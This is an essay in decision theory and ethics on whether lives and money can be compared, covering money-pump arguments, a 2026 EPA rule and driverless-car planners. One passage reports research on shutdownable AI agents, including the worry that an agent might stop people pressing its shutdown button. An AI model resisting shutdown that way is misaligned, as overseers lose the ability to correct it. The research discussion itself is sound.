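Chang objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Another problem is that a relationship could require a false belief. Parents may need to believe that their child is exceptional, for example, and most of them are wrong. Raz can answer that the conventions of marriage help to create the good of companionship, so there is no separate fact about its monetary value that spouses could get wrong. That is plausible for marriage but much less so for staying alive, which is good for people whatever their conventions.

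In a more general argument, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that something is good if it is rational to value it, and that people value different goods in different ways. They may love a child, respect a colleague and merely use a car. In her view, a comparison of two goods' overall value is true or false only if making it would serve some practical purpose, and often it would not.

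One reason is that comparing may be pointless. Anderson thinks it would be foolish and boring to rank every work of art by its beauty. Chang replies that people sometimes need to make such comparisons. If a museum is flooding and its staff can carry out only one painting, they have good reason to ask which is better. Anderson also thinks people should leave some choices to whim, such as how to spend a free Sunday, but Chang points out that few choices are like this.

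Anderson's remaining reason is that goods can play such different roles in deliberation that it makes no sense to compare them directly. Suppose someone can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She will ordinarily think about what she owes her mother and her friend, not about how much each is worth. Chang replies that Anderson assumes goods can be compared only if they share some value. The town council's strict priority for lives over parkland showed that people can rank options without a common unit.

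Of Chang's replies to Anderson, the one about pointless comparisons is the most damaging in the case of safety regulation. Anderson's test is whether there is a practical reason to compare, and an agency that has to decide how much pollution to allow has one. Anderson's criticism of the wage calculation, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), is stronger. A miner may take a dangerous job because he has children to support and no better offer. His wage then reflects his obligations and the local labour market, and is poor evidence of how much he values his own safety. This is a good reason to distrust prices based on wages, but it doesn't show how the agency could manage without a price.

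### Prices that nobody set

Defenders of pricing reply that every budget implies a price, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a highway agency has $100 million to spend and four possible projects:

| Project | Cost | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash barriers | $20 million | 10 | $2 million |
| Street lighting | $50 million | 10 | $5 million |
| Bridge railings | $30 million | 2 | $15 million |
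| Tunnel sprinklers | $30 million | 1 | $30 million |

The agency can save the most lives by paying for everything except the sprinklers. It then spends $15 million per life saved on the railings but refuses to spend $30 million per life on the sprinklers, just as it would if it had priced a life between those two figures.

But the agency never had to compare lives with money. It only had to judge that saving 22 people is better than saving 21, which any critic of pricing can accept. The implied price is a by-product of the budget's size. Defenders of pricing are right that the agency cannot avoid implying a price, but this doesn't show that there is a correct exchange rate between lives and money.

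Implied prices vary enormously when nobody compares them. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing deaths in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. At those medians, a given sum spent on medical care would save about 147 times as many years of life as the same sum spent on controlling toxic substances.

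In a study published the following year, Tengs and the risk analyst John Graham estimated that the country was spending $21.4 billion a year on 185 such measures and saving about 56,700 lives. They calculated that the same money, spent differently, could have saved about 60,200 more. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that governments had never adopted many of the expensive environmental measures in the data, so there was no spending on those measures to redirect. Her objection weakens the estimate of 60,200 lives more than it weakens the evidence that costs per life vary. Some variation may also be reasonable, since people may be entitled to more protection from pollution that others impose on them than from risks they choose to take.

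Regulators face a harder problem than the highway agency because they usually have no fixed budget. Companies and their customers pay for most rules, so regulators need another way to decide when a rule costs too much. Someone who believes lives and money are incommensurable could suggest a range. Regulators might adopt any rule that costs less than $5 million per life saved, reject any that costs more than $20 million, and use their discretion in between. This is maximising in Sen's sense, since they never choose an option that is worse than another available one.

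Agencies that use their discretion differently can save fewer lives for the same money. Suppose two rules each cost $18 million, and one agency adopts a rule that saves one life while another rejects a rule that would save three. Each decision is permissible on its own, but if the agencies had made the opposite decisions, two more people would have lived at no extra cost. A common price of $14.2 million per life saved would have prevented this, as would any other price between $6 million and $18 million. The agencies need to agree on a price, much as drivers need to agree on a side of the road, but it does not have to be the uniquely correct one.

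### The obvious question and the tragic question

Martha Nussbaum, whose account of Agamemnon stressed how he felt after deciding, thinks that even a good price for a saved life leaves out a moral question. In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), she separates the obvious question of which option is better from the tragic question of whether any option is free of serious moral wrong. She accepts that cost-benefit analysis can help with the obvious question, but even the best option may involve a serious wrong.

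One of Nussbaum's examples is poor families in India who depend on their children's wages. It may be better for such a family to send a child to work than to go hungry, but a child who never learns to read has still lost something that every citizen ought to have. She praises the state of Kerala for changing the situation. Schools there offered flexible hours, so that children could still do some work, and a free midday meal that helped make up for their lost wages.

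An economist could rightly answer that, in principle, a thorough cost-benefit analysis would have included the school meal as another option. But analysts can compare only the options that someone has thought of, and an official who has found the best one on the list may see no reason to look for more. She has a reason if she knows that even the best option wrongs somebody, and so leaves a remainder.

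The tragic question also separates cases that have the same cost under the value of a statistical life. Suppose a higher speed limit and a factory's smoke would each cause ten deaths a year. Each would count as a cost of $142 million. Drivers accept some risk from one another in return for faster travel, so it isn't clear that the higher limit wrongs any of them. People who live downwind of the factory may get nothing in return for the risk, and nobody asked for their consent.

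### When deliberation looks bad

Psychologists have studied how people react when somebody else compares a life with money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), by Tetlock and colleagues, describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who has to decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. Some participants read that the operation would cost $1 million, which the hospital could instead spend on equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. Others read that another, equally ill boy also needed the only available liver, which is a tragic trade-off between two sacred values. The researchers also varied which option Robert chose and whether he decided easily or only after long thought.

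In the tragic version, participants thought better of Robert if he deliberated for a long time, whichever boy he saved. In the taboo version, they condemned him for choosing the money, and long deliberation counted against him even if he saved Johnny.

These reactions resemble the indignation in Raz's example, in which even considering the offer seems disloyal. They are weaker evidence about whether lives and money can be compared, because the taboo may come from a mistake about what money does. Better equipment and better doctors would presumably save other patients. If participants had read that the $1 million would save three other children, the trade-off would have been tragic rather than taboo, and Robert's hesitation might have seemed admirable. Safety regulators often face tragic trade-offs of this kind, because money spent on one rule can't be spent on another.

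Guzmán, Barbato, Sznycer and colleagues (2022) asked whether people's moral trade-offs are consistent enough to fit a ranking. Their *PNAS* paper, *A Moral Trade-off System Produces Intuitive Judgments That Are Rational and Coherent*, describes a war that one country is certain to win. By bombing enemy civilians, that country could end the war sooner, and fewer soldiers would die. Participants said how many civilians it would be right to sacrifice, and they could choose either extreme or a compromise. They answered many versions of the problem, which varied in how many soldiers would survive for each civilian killed.

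The researchers then applied a consistency test from economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A participant contradicts herself if she chooses plan X over plan Y in one version but chooses Y in another version where she could have had a plan that saves as many civilians as X and more soldiers. Many participants chose compromises, and their answers were largely consistent. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind ranks possible solutions by how right they are and selects the highest-ranked one available, which would make human moral judgement much like a scoring function.

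Passing the test means that some ranking fits a person's answers, not that the person used one. Someone who always chose the point halfway between the two extremes would pass without ranking anything. The participants also had to answer every time, so they could not report that two plans were unranked. They were comparing lives with lives, which people do not treat as taboo, so their consistency does not conflict with Tetlock's results. It does count against the view that people can make moral trade-offs only arbitrarily, and it suggests that many of them could accept an explicit rate, though not necessarily the same one.

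### The EPA stops pricing clean air

On 15 January 2026 the EPA published a final rule on emissions from new gas turbines. These emissions include nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). The accompanying *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) said the agency would no longer put a money value on the benefits of reducing either pollutant. The agency said its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected in particular to multiplying tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, because a ton does more harm in some places than in others. It would continue to count tons, and would resume putting a money value on the benefits once it had enough confidence in its models.

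The EPA claimed only that it did not know enough about how many lives and illnesses were at stake and what they were worth. In Sen's terms, the gap in its ranking is tentative. Raz and Anderson object instead that lives and money have no exchange rate.

Uncertainty is also a poor reason for giving no estimate. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, told Hirji in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the agency could have published a range, as it had before. Resources for the Future adds that the agency's software already produces ranges for the number of health effects and their value. The EPA also continued to put a dollar figure on compliance costs, though these are uncertain too.

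An agency spokesperson told Hirji that not pricing a health effect "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" it. The executive order that governs such analyses supports this distinction, since it tells agencies to consider benefits they can describe only in words. The rule also did not legally depend on the missing figure. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that Congress told the EPA to set air standards without weighing industry's costs against health benefits in money. The agency also tightened the limits for some turbines, at an estimated cost of $19.4 million, which it would have had no reason to do if it had given cleaner air no weight.

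In the published totals, however, the health benefits counted for nothing. The EPA also loosened the limit for large, highly efficient turbines that run less than 45% of the time. These burn less fuel but emit more nitrogen oxides than the turbines that the agency assumed companies would otherwise build. It set out the effects as follows, with costs for 2025 to 2032 discounted at 3% a year:

| | Tighter limits | Looser limit | Both together |
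|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $19.4 million | Saves $53.2–106.4 million | Saves $33.8–87.0 million |
| Nitrogen oxides in 2032 | 578 tons less | 282–563 tons more | 15–296 tons less |
| Deaths and illnesses | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

The ranges depend on how many of the efficient turbines companies build. In total through 2032, the rule could reduce emissions by 765 tons or increase them by 220. Building more of these turbines raises both the savings and the emissions. The EPA described the rule as cost-saving without knowing whether it would make the air cleaner or dirtier over those eight years. The savings estimate includes 30 years of fuel savings for each efficient turbine, while the emissions figures stop in 2032.

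The EPA's figures still imply a price. At a 3% discount rate, each efficient turbine saves about $26 million over its lifetime, after the extra cost of building it, and emits about 117 more tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If later tons are discounted like dollars, the lifetime total is about 2,300 tons. Leaving other effects aside, the savings outweigh the harm only if a ton does less than about $11,300 worth of damage, or about $8,800 at a 7% discount rate, and the agency has not said whether it does.

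Someone who agrees with Anderson could object to pricing deaths in dollars and still want to know how many people would die. The EPA describes asthma, lung damage and premature death in words but does not estimate the number of cases. The environmental lawyer Richard Revesz said in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore when the costs have one. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the agency had valued the long-term health benefits of its 2024 proposal for the rule at up to $670 million. That proposal would also have cut emissions by much more than the final rule, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*.

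Arnold & Porter collected some of the angry reactions, including a *New York Times* headline that the EPA had valued human life at "Zero Dollars". In 1985 *The Washington Post* had complained that the Reagan administration might value a life at less than its readers thought. In 2026 people were outraged because officials had stopped pricing lives, apparently because they took the missing price to mean zero, whereas Tetlock's experiments would lead us to expect outrage when officials do set a price.

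Agencies can give weight to benefits they haven't priced. In 2024 the EPA tightened its limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that the agency estimated the limits would cost companies $860 million between 2028 and 2037 and bring $430 million in health and climate benefits. The EPA adopted them even though the benefits it had priced were only half the cost. It repealed the limits in February 2026, and its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) presents the savings in compliance costs as a gain for American families.

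Pricing the health effects of a rule can reverse the result of a cost-benefit analysis. In September 2026 the EPA also repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. Those limits would have reduced ozone and fine particles too. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the value of the lost health benefits alone at more than double the savings the agency claimed.

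## A trader whose preferences have gaps

Two agencies that use their discretion differently can save fewer lives than they could have for the same money, even if each decision is permissible. One person can run into similar trouble alone. Suppose a trader judges possessions by two standards, beauty and historical interest. She prefers one thing to another if and only if it scores higher on at least one standard and no lower on the other. She owns a painting, A, that scores 10 for beauty and 4 for historical interest, written (10, 4). A dealer offers her an old map, B, that scores (4, 10). Each scores higher on one standard and lower on the other, so she has no preference and may swap. The dealer then offers her another painting, A-minus, that scores (9, 3). It is more beautiful than the map but less interesting, so she may swap again. She now owns a painting that is worse on both standards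 than the one she started with, though she never acted against a preference.

The trader prefers A to A-minus, so she would then pay the dealer a little to have her first painting back. She would own what she owned at the start but have less money, and the dealer could begin again. Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump, and some conclude that a rational person must have a complete ranking.

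### What the completeness axiom asks for

The completeness axiom requires an agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. It is one of four axioms that together imply expected utility theory, in which a rational agent has a utility function for outcomes and ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility.

The trader has a preference gap between A and B, because she neither prefers one nor is indifferent. If she were indifferent, she would prefer a slightly better painting to the map. But a painting that scored (11, 5) would be less interesting than the map, so she would still have no preference. The same pattern appears in the small-improvement argument about careers.

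*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that people often defend the completeness axiom by saying that "people, in the end, make choices". The trader will go home with either the painting or the map, but taking the map today doesn't show that she prefers it, because she might take the painting tomorrow. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, 2023). Aumann thought it was inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept as a standard for them.

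The axiom requires a method for ranking any two options, not a ranking of every possible pair held in mind, which nobody could manage. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, compares this to a calculator, which can add any two numbers someone enters without storing every sum. The trader's method gives no answer for A and B. If that is a fault, it has to be because of what happens to people with gaps in their preferences.

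### Refusing the second swap

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh gives three reasons why someone who keeps switching between law and music has misunderstood what makes those careers worth choosing. First, constant switching is close to having no career at all. Second, a career goes well only if the person sticks to it. Third, success may require people to care about what their own career offers, so that the other's attractions no longer count for them in the same way.

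These are good reasons not to change careers every year, but they don't apply to the trader. A painting is no less beautiful because she owned a map last week, and she can enjoy each thing for as long as she has it.

John Broome's more general account of why people stick to a choice applies to both the trader and Sartre's student. When the trader chose B over A, she also rejected A-minus, so she may take A-minus now only if she repudiates that decision. She will then be worse off than she could have been, but Broome denies that this is irrational in itself. His view explains what is odd about the two swaps, but a trader who sincerely changed her mind at every offer could still lose a great deal without ever being irrational by his test.

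A stricter rule is never to take anything worse than an option already declined. The trader declined A when she took the map, so she may not now take A-minus. She may keep the map or accept something that is not worse than A.

A simpler rule, to refuse every swap except for something she prefers, is too cautious. Suppose the dealer will offer B for A and then A-plus, the painting that scores (11, 5), for B. A trader who refuses to give up A for B misses the chance to own A-plus, which is better than A on both standards. The rule about declined options lets her take B and then A-plus.

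### Four offers from a cleverer dealer

Gustafsson thinks the trader can't justify refusing A-minus by pointing out that she once had A. When the dealer offers A-minus for the map, A is no longer available, so having given it up is a sunk cost, like money already spent on a bad film. He relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. The trader can reach only A-minus and B, and she prefers neither to the other, so she may take either.

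But Gustafsson also holds that it is irrational for her to end up with A-minus when she knew she could have kept A. He argues that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational. The second swap isn't, so the first must be. He adds that whether the first swap is rational can't depend on what she actually does later. She should therefore refuse to swap A for B whenever A-minus might follow, even if she would have kept the map.

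This caution protects the trader from the first dealer, who was never certain to make a profit anyway, since she might have kept the map. Gustafsson then describes a series of offers that exploits the caution. The trader starts with A and knows all four offers in advance. Trading ends if she accepts one, and she keeps A if she refuses them all.

| Offer | What the dealer offers for A | Scores |
|---|---|---|
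| First | A-minus | (9, 3) |
| Second | A still worse painting | (8, 2) |
| Third | B | (4, 10) |
| Fourth | A slightly worse map | (3, 9) |

She works backwards from the last offer. At the fourth offer she could keep A or take the worse map, and neither would be irrational. At the third offer, refusing B might therefore leave her with the worse map, and the other possible result, A, is not better than B, so, being cautious, she would take B. At the second offer, then, she is choosing between the (8, 2) painting and B, and might take either because she has no preference. At the first offer, refusing A-minus might leave her with the (8, 2) painting, which is worse than A-minus, or with B, which is not better than A-minus. So she accepts A-minus, although she could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

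Given Gustafsson's principles, the trader's preferences in this example require her to lose, whereas in the first example they only permitted it. If the gaps in her preferences are wide enough to remain after many small losses, a dealer can add offers and take a large sum from her.

### Remembering what one has declined

The result changes if the trader may not take anything worse than an option she has declined. By the fourth offer she has declined B, so she can't take the worse map and keeps A. At the third offer she may therefore either take B or refuse it and end up with A. At the second offer she can't take the (8, 2) painting, because she has already declined A-minus. Refusing the first offer will therefore leave her with A or B. A is better than A-minus and B is no worse, so the same caution that ruined her before now leads her to refuse.

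Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a rule of this kind. At each point, the agent sets aside any available plan that is worse than another. She may then follow any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that, under assumptions that include stable preferences, an agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. This holds whether she makes a new plan at every step, works backwards from the end, or chooses one plan and keeps to it.

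Petersen and Gustafsson agree about the mathematics. Petersen's rule violates separability, because it makes the choice between A-minus and B depend on whether the trader could have kept A earlier. *There are no coherence theorems* makes the more general point that money-pump arguments are not theorems, since they need substantive assumptions that may be false.

The assumption seems doubtful here. Ignoring sunk costs is usually good advice because people who honour them accept a worse future for the sake of the past, like someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. But the trader gives up nothing she prefers by keeping the map, because Petersen's rule only narrows her choice among options that her preferences leave open. Gustafsson also needs the past to matter in some way, because what makes it irrational to end up with A-minus is that she could have kept A. He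 counts this against the whole series of choices but not against the choice that completes it.

Separability still has some appeal. Suppose another trader has the same preferences but started with the map. Petersen's rule allows her to swap it for A-minus but forbids the first trader from making the same swap, although they have the same options and care about the same things. The rule also depends on memory, because the first trader can't follow it if she forgets that she once owned A. But it is hard to see why a trader who does remember should ignore what she knows.

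Assigning scores to the map and A-minus could not produce this behaviour, because the trader's choice between them depends on how she came to face it. A scoring function could produce it only if it scored whole histories instead of the things she owns.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Petersen's article that such an agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen replied that a complete ranking would make wrong predictions. Suppose the trader can choose from A, A-plus and B. She may take A-plus or B but never A, which fits a complete ranking that treats A-plus and B as equal. Suppose her options are instead A-plus, B and B-plus, where B-plus is a map that scores (5, 11). The same ranking implies that she will take B-plus, because it is better than B and therefore better than A-plus, but she might take A-plus.

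Both men were interested in artificial agents that would let people switch them off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving an agent preference gaps between outcomes in which people press its shutdown button at different times, so that it would have no reason to give anything up to change the timing. Wentworth worried that an agent that settled on a plan in which nobody presses the button would then stop people from pressing it. Petersen agreed that his rule alone could not prevent this, and said that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions meant to do so.

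### Utility without completeness

Aumann showed in 1962 that an agent whose preferences have gaps, and so violate the completeness axiom, still has a utility function if the other usual assumptions hold. The function gives a higher number to whichever of two options she prefers, but a higher number no longer shows that she prefers that option. The trader could add her two scores together, which gives A 14, B 14 and A-minus 12. These totals correctly put A above A-minus, but they also put B above A-minus and make A equal to B, and she holds neither view. She could equally well count beauty twice, which gives A 24 and B 18.

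If she always chose by one of these functions, she would never act against her preferences, and no dealer could money-pump her. This gives her a practical reason to fill her gaps, much as agencies have a reason to agree on a price for a saved life. But in both cases, the benefit doesn't show that one way of filling the gaps is correct.

In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that, under technical conditions, a set of utility functions can represent an agent whose preferences have gaps but satisfy the other axioms. She regards one gamble as at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high on every function in the set. The trader's set contains one function for beauty and one for historical interest. If a single function is enough, the agent has a complete ranking. *The shape of incomplete preferences* discusses sets that contain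 probabilities as well as utilities, which can represent someone who is also undecided about how likely things are.

A set of functions describes what the trader prefers but doesn't determine what she should do when it leaves several options open. In *Hard Choices* (1986), the American philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an option is admissible if it is best under at least one evaluation that the conflict hasn't ruled out. Levi included weighted averages of the conflicting standards among these evaluations.

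Levi's rule is stricter than maximising in Sen's sense. Suppose the trader can choose A, B or a vase, C, that scores (6, 6). The vase beats A for historical interest and B for beauty, so she prefers neither to it and a maximiser may take it. But if she weights the standards equally, A and B score 7 and the vase scores 6. Any other weighting raises A or B above 7 and leaves the vase at 6. The vase is therefore never best, so Levi's rule excludes it. A vase that scored (8, 8) would be admissible, because it would come first on equal weights.

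Levi allowed people to choose between admissible options using a value they had left out of the main comparison. The trader might take the map because it is easier to store, without thinking it is better overall. Levi's rule doesn't stop the money pump if she applies it to each swap separately, because A-minus beats the map on beauty. If she applies it at the start to all the plans open to her, it rules out A-minus, because A is better on every weighting.

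### Hare's sweetened gamble

Chance creates another problem for people with gaps. In *Take the Sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare considers two gambles on one toss of a fair coin. With the trader's scores, they look like this:

| | Heads | Tails | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened gamble | A-plus (11, 5) | B-plus (5, 11) | (8, 8) |
| Plain gamble | B (4, 10) | A (10, 4) | (7, 7) |

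The sweetened gamble is better on average by both standards. But compared with the plain gamble, it gives the trader A-plus instead of B if the coin lands heads, and B-plus instead of A if it lands tails. She has no preference between the two prizes in either case, so she knows in advance that, however the coin lands, she won't prefer what she got to what the plain gamble would have given her.

Hare concludes that she should take the sweetened gamble. A good argument for this starts by changing the plain gamble so that heads gives A and tails gives B. The trader still has an even chance of each prize and doesn't care which side of the coin gives which, so the change makes no difference to her. The sweetened gamble now gives her a better prize than the plain one however the coin lands. This reasoning relies on stochastic dominance, which here implies that the gamble with better chances of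 better prizes is better. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, describe it as one of the most widely accepted principles in decision theory.

Several philosophers, including Miriam Schoenfield and Ryan Doody, accept a principle that conflicts with Hare's conclusion. They hold that one gamble can be better than another only if its prize would be at least as good on some result of the toss. Tarsney and colleagues call such views deferentialist. On these views, the trader should defer to what she would think if she knew how the coin had landed, and she knows that she would then have no preference.

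But she would learn from the result only which standard had gained. Compared with the plain gamble, the sweetened one gives her 7 more points of beauty and 5 fewer of historical interest if the coin lands heads, and 5 fewer points of beauty and 7 more of historical interest if it lands tails. She can't say whether a gain of 7 on one standard makes up for a loss of 5 on the other. Before the toss she doesn't have to, because each standard has an even chance of gaining 7 or losing 5.

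### A gamble better than any of its prizes

Someone who agrees with Hare might still accept a weaker principle, which Lederman calls Negative Dominance. Under this principle, an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers at least one of the first gamble's prizes to at least one of the second's. A preference for the sweetened gamble meets this condition because the trader prefers A-plus to A.

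Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, tests the principle with Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She would not prefer gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles to keeping what she has, nor would she prefer gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks. Yet a coin toss between these two trades would give her, on average, one extra marble and one extra matchstick, which she would certainly like to have.

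The trader is in Mira's position if she owns the vase, which scores (6, 6). Swapping it for A would gain her 4 points of beauty and lose her 2 of historical interest, while B would do the reverse. She prefers neither to the vase. But a coin toss between A and B has average scores of (7, 7), so someone who goes by averages will prefer the toss to the vase.

At first Lederman found this preference bizarre. The trader can't decide when she is offered all three things, but her decision becomes easy if the dealer instead offers her the vase or a coin toss between the other two. Yet she doesn't enjoy gambling, and the coin can only give her something she doesn't prefer to the vase. Averages also lose information. A toss between (10, 10) and (4, 4) has the same average scores as a toss between A and B, but it could give her something plainly better than the vase.

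Lederman then found that the trader can reach the same preference without averaging across both standards at once. Two assumptions are enough. First, if the prizes of a gamble differ on just one standard, she values the gamble at its average. Second, if she prefers one gamble to another, or is indifferent between them, she keeps that attitude when each is mixed with the same chance of a third gamble. This is the independence axiom, another of the four behind expected utility theory.

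Consider a fair four-sided die that gives the prizes in the middle column:

| Roll | Original prize | Improved prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 6) | (10, 6) |
| 2 | (6, 2) | (10, 2) |
| 3 | (6, 10) | (6, 10) |
| 4 | (2, 6) | (2, 10) |

1. The original prizes for rolls 1 and 4 differ only in beauty and average (6, 6). Those for rolls 2 and 3 differ only in historical interest and also average (6, 6).
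2. By independence, the trader is therefore indifferent between the original die and the vase.
3. The improved die gives a better prize on rolls 2 and 4 and the same prizes otherwise, so she prefers it to the vase.
4. The improved prizes for rolls 1 and 2 now differ only in historical interest, and they average (10, 4), which is A. Those for rolls 3 and 4 differ only in beauty and average (4, 10), which is B.
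5. By independence again, the improved die is exactly as good as a coin toss between A and B.

So she should prefer the coin toss to the vase, but that preference would violate Negative Dominance. Anyone who accepts gaps like hers has to reject Negative Dominance, independence or the assumption about single standards. Someone with a complete ranking can keep all three, and this is the argument for completeness.

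### Two lives and a coin

Tarsney and colleagues give a similar argument about what is good for people, which doesn't use independence. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and a slightly better artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. Two lotteries each use a coin toss to decide how two people live. In the first, one person becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin determines who gets which life. In the second, both get the better artist's life on heads and the banker's life on tails.

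Suppose an artist's life scores (10, 4) for creative freedom and financial security, a banker's (4, 10) and a better artist's (11, 5). The first lottery makes one of two people an artist and the other a banker, with even chances of who gets which life, so the total is always (14, 14). The second gives both people the better artist's life or both a banker's, with even chances, so the total is either (22, 10) or (8, 20). Each of these totals is higher than (14, 14) on one count and lower on the other, so by Negative Dominance the second lottery is not better. Yet it improves both people's prospects, because each has the same chance of a banker's life as before and would otherwise get the better artist's life instead of the ordinary one. It is hard to believe that this doesn't make the second lottery better overall.

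Some egalitarians reject principles based only on each person's prospects, because they also care how people's lives compare after the coin has landed. That concern gives them little reason to reject such principles here, since the second lottery gives both people the same kind of life.

Another worry is that principles of this kind, which economists call Pareto principles, can go wrong when there are gaps. Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, distinguishes two versions. According to Strong Pareto, one option is better than another if it is better for someone and *at least as good* for everyone else. Many well-known authors write "not worse" instead of "at least as good", and Hedden calls the result Super-Strong Pareto. The two versions are the same if every pair of lives is ranked, but with gaps the second leads to a circle. Suppose three people can receive A-plus, A and B in three ways:

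| | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | A-plus | B | A |
| Plan 2 | A | A-plus | B |
| Plan 3 | B | A | A-plus |

Plan 1 is better than plan 2 for the first person, plan 2 is better than plan 3 for the second, and plan 3 is better than plan 1 for the third. In each comparison, the plan that is better for one person is not worse for the others. Super-Strong Pareto therefore implies that plan 1 is better than plan 2, plan 2 is better than plan 3, and plan 3 is better than plan 1, which is impossible.

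It is a mistake to treat a gap in preferences as a tie. If two options are tied for everyone else, a benefit to one person breaks the tie, but a small benefit may not settle a gap. Hedden argues that Broome's collapsing argument against incommensurability makes this mistake and so assumes what it is meant to prove. *Share the Sugar* avoids the mistake because its principle applies only when one option's prospects are at least as good for everyone, and the second lottery is better for both people.

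### Which principle to give up

Lederman shows that a theory with gaps can consistently keep Negative Dominance if it gives up independence. Theories that use sets of utility functions instead keep independence and give up Negative Dominance, because they evaluate each gamble by its average utility on every function in the set. They therefore rank the coin toss above the vase.

The second approach explains well why Negative Dominance fails. Suppose the trader fills her gaps by giving beauty and historical interest any fixed weights that add up to 1. The coin toss then scores 7 and the vase 6. At least one of the two prizes also scores 7 or more. This is A if beauty has more weight and B if historical interest does. Every such ranking therefore puts at least one prize above the vase, but which prize depends on the weights.

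This explanation is most natural for people who think, like Broome, that gaps are a kind of vagueness. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) distinguishes incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs unranked, from indeterminate ones. If the trader's preferences are indeterminate, it is settled that one of the prizes beats the vase, but not which one. Tarsney and colleagues also think that believers in incomparability would do best to give up Negative Dominance, especially if they understand gaps in this way. The drawback, except for those who already agree with Hare, is that they can't then be deferentialists about his gambles, because the sweetened gamble comes out ahead on every weighting.

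If the gaps are not a matter of vagueness, none of the complete rankings is the trader's own, and it is less clear why their agreement should matter to her. But she has another reason to prefer the coin toss. Suppose the dealer offers her the same choice a hundred times, with a new toss each time, and her scores add up. A hundred vases would give her (600, 600). A hundred tosses would give her a higher score on both standards unless the coin landed the same way 67 times or more, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand. Someone who accepts Negative Dominance can't prefer a single toss to a single vase, even though she can prefer the hundred tosses to the hundred vases.

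## The weighted cost function of a driverless car

The trader could take as long as she liked over each offer. A driverless car has to choose a path over and over again while it is moving, and stopping is also a choice. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes the usual method. At every time step the planner, the software that decides where the car goes next, compares several trajectories, which are paths with a speed at each point. It gives each trajectory a cost for safety, comfort, progress, position in the lane and energy use. It then multiplies each cost by a weight and adds up the results:

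total cost = (weight₁ × danger) + (weight₂ × discomfort) + (weight₃ × delay) + …

The car follows the trajectory with the lowest weighted total. Combining scores on several objectives into one number is called scalarisation. The weights set the exchange rates between objectives. If danger has a weight of 20 and delay a weight of 2, the planner will add up to ten units of delay to avoid one unit of danger.

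According to Wang, engineers choose the weights by testing them in scenarios, and much of the research on planners aims to find weights that work reliably in many driving conditions. Nobody claims that the weights are morally correct, but they still imply a rate of exchange between danger and delay, just as the highway agency's budget implied a price for a life. Wang also cites the view that the real ethical question about driverless cars is how they distribute risk during ordinary driving. For example, the room a car leaves when it overtakes a cyclist affects the risk to the cyclist, the passengers and the oncoming traffic.

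### The trajectory that no weights select

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist and the planner finds three trajectories. A stays well back, C overtakes at once and passes close to the cyclist, and B edges past slowly with a bit more room. The table gives their scores out of ten for safety and progress. Higher is better, so the planner now looks for the highest total instead of the lowest cost.

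| Trajectory | Safety | Progress | Total with equal weights | Total with 51% of the weight on safety | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 5.57 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 5.43 | 2 |

If safety has weight w and progress has weight 1 − w, A scores 2 + 7w, C scores 9 − 7w and B always scores 5. The scores for A and C add up to 11 whatever w is, so at least one of them is 5.5 or more, and no weighted sum selects B. But B is Pareto-optimal, because no other trajectory is better on one objective without being worse on the other.

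At equal weights, A and C tie. If the engineers move one percentage point of weight to safety, the car stays behind the cyclist, and if they move it to progress, the car squeezes past. No weighting in between produces the moderate behaviour.

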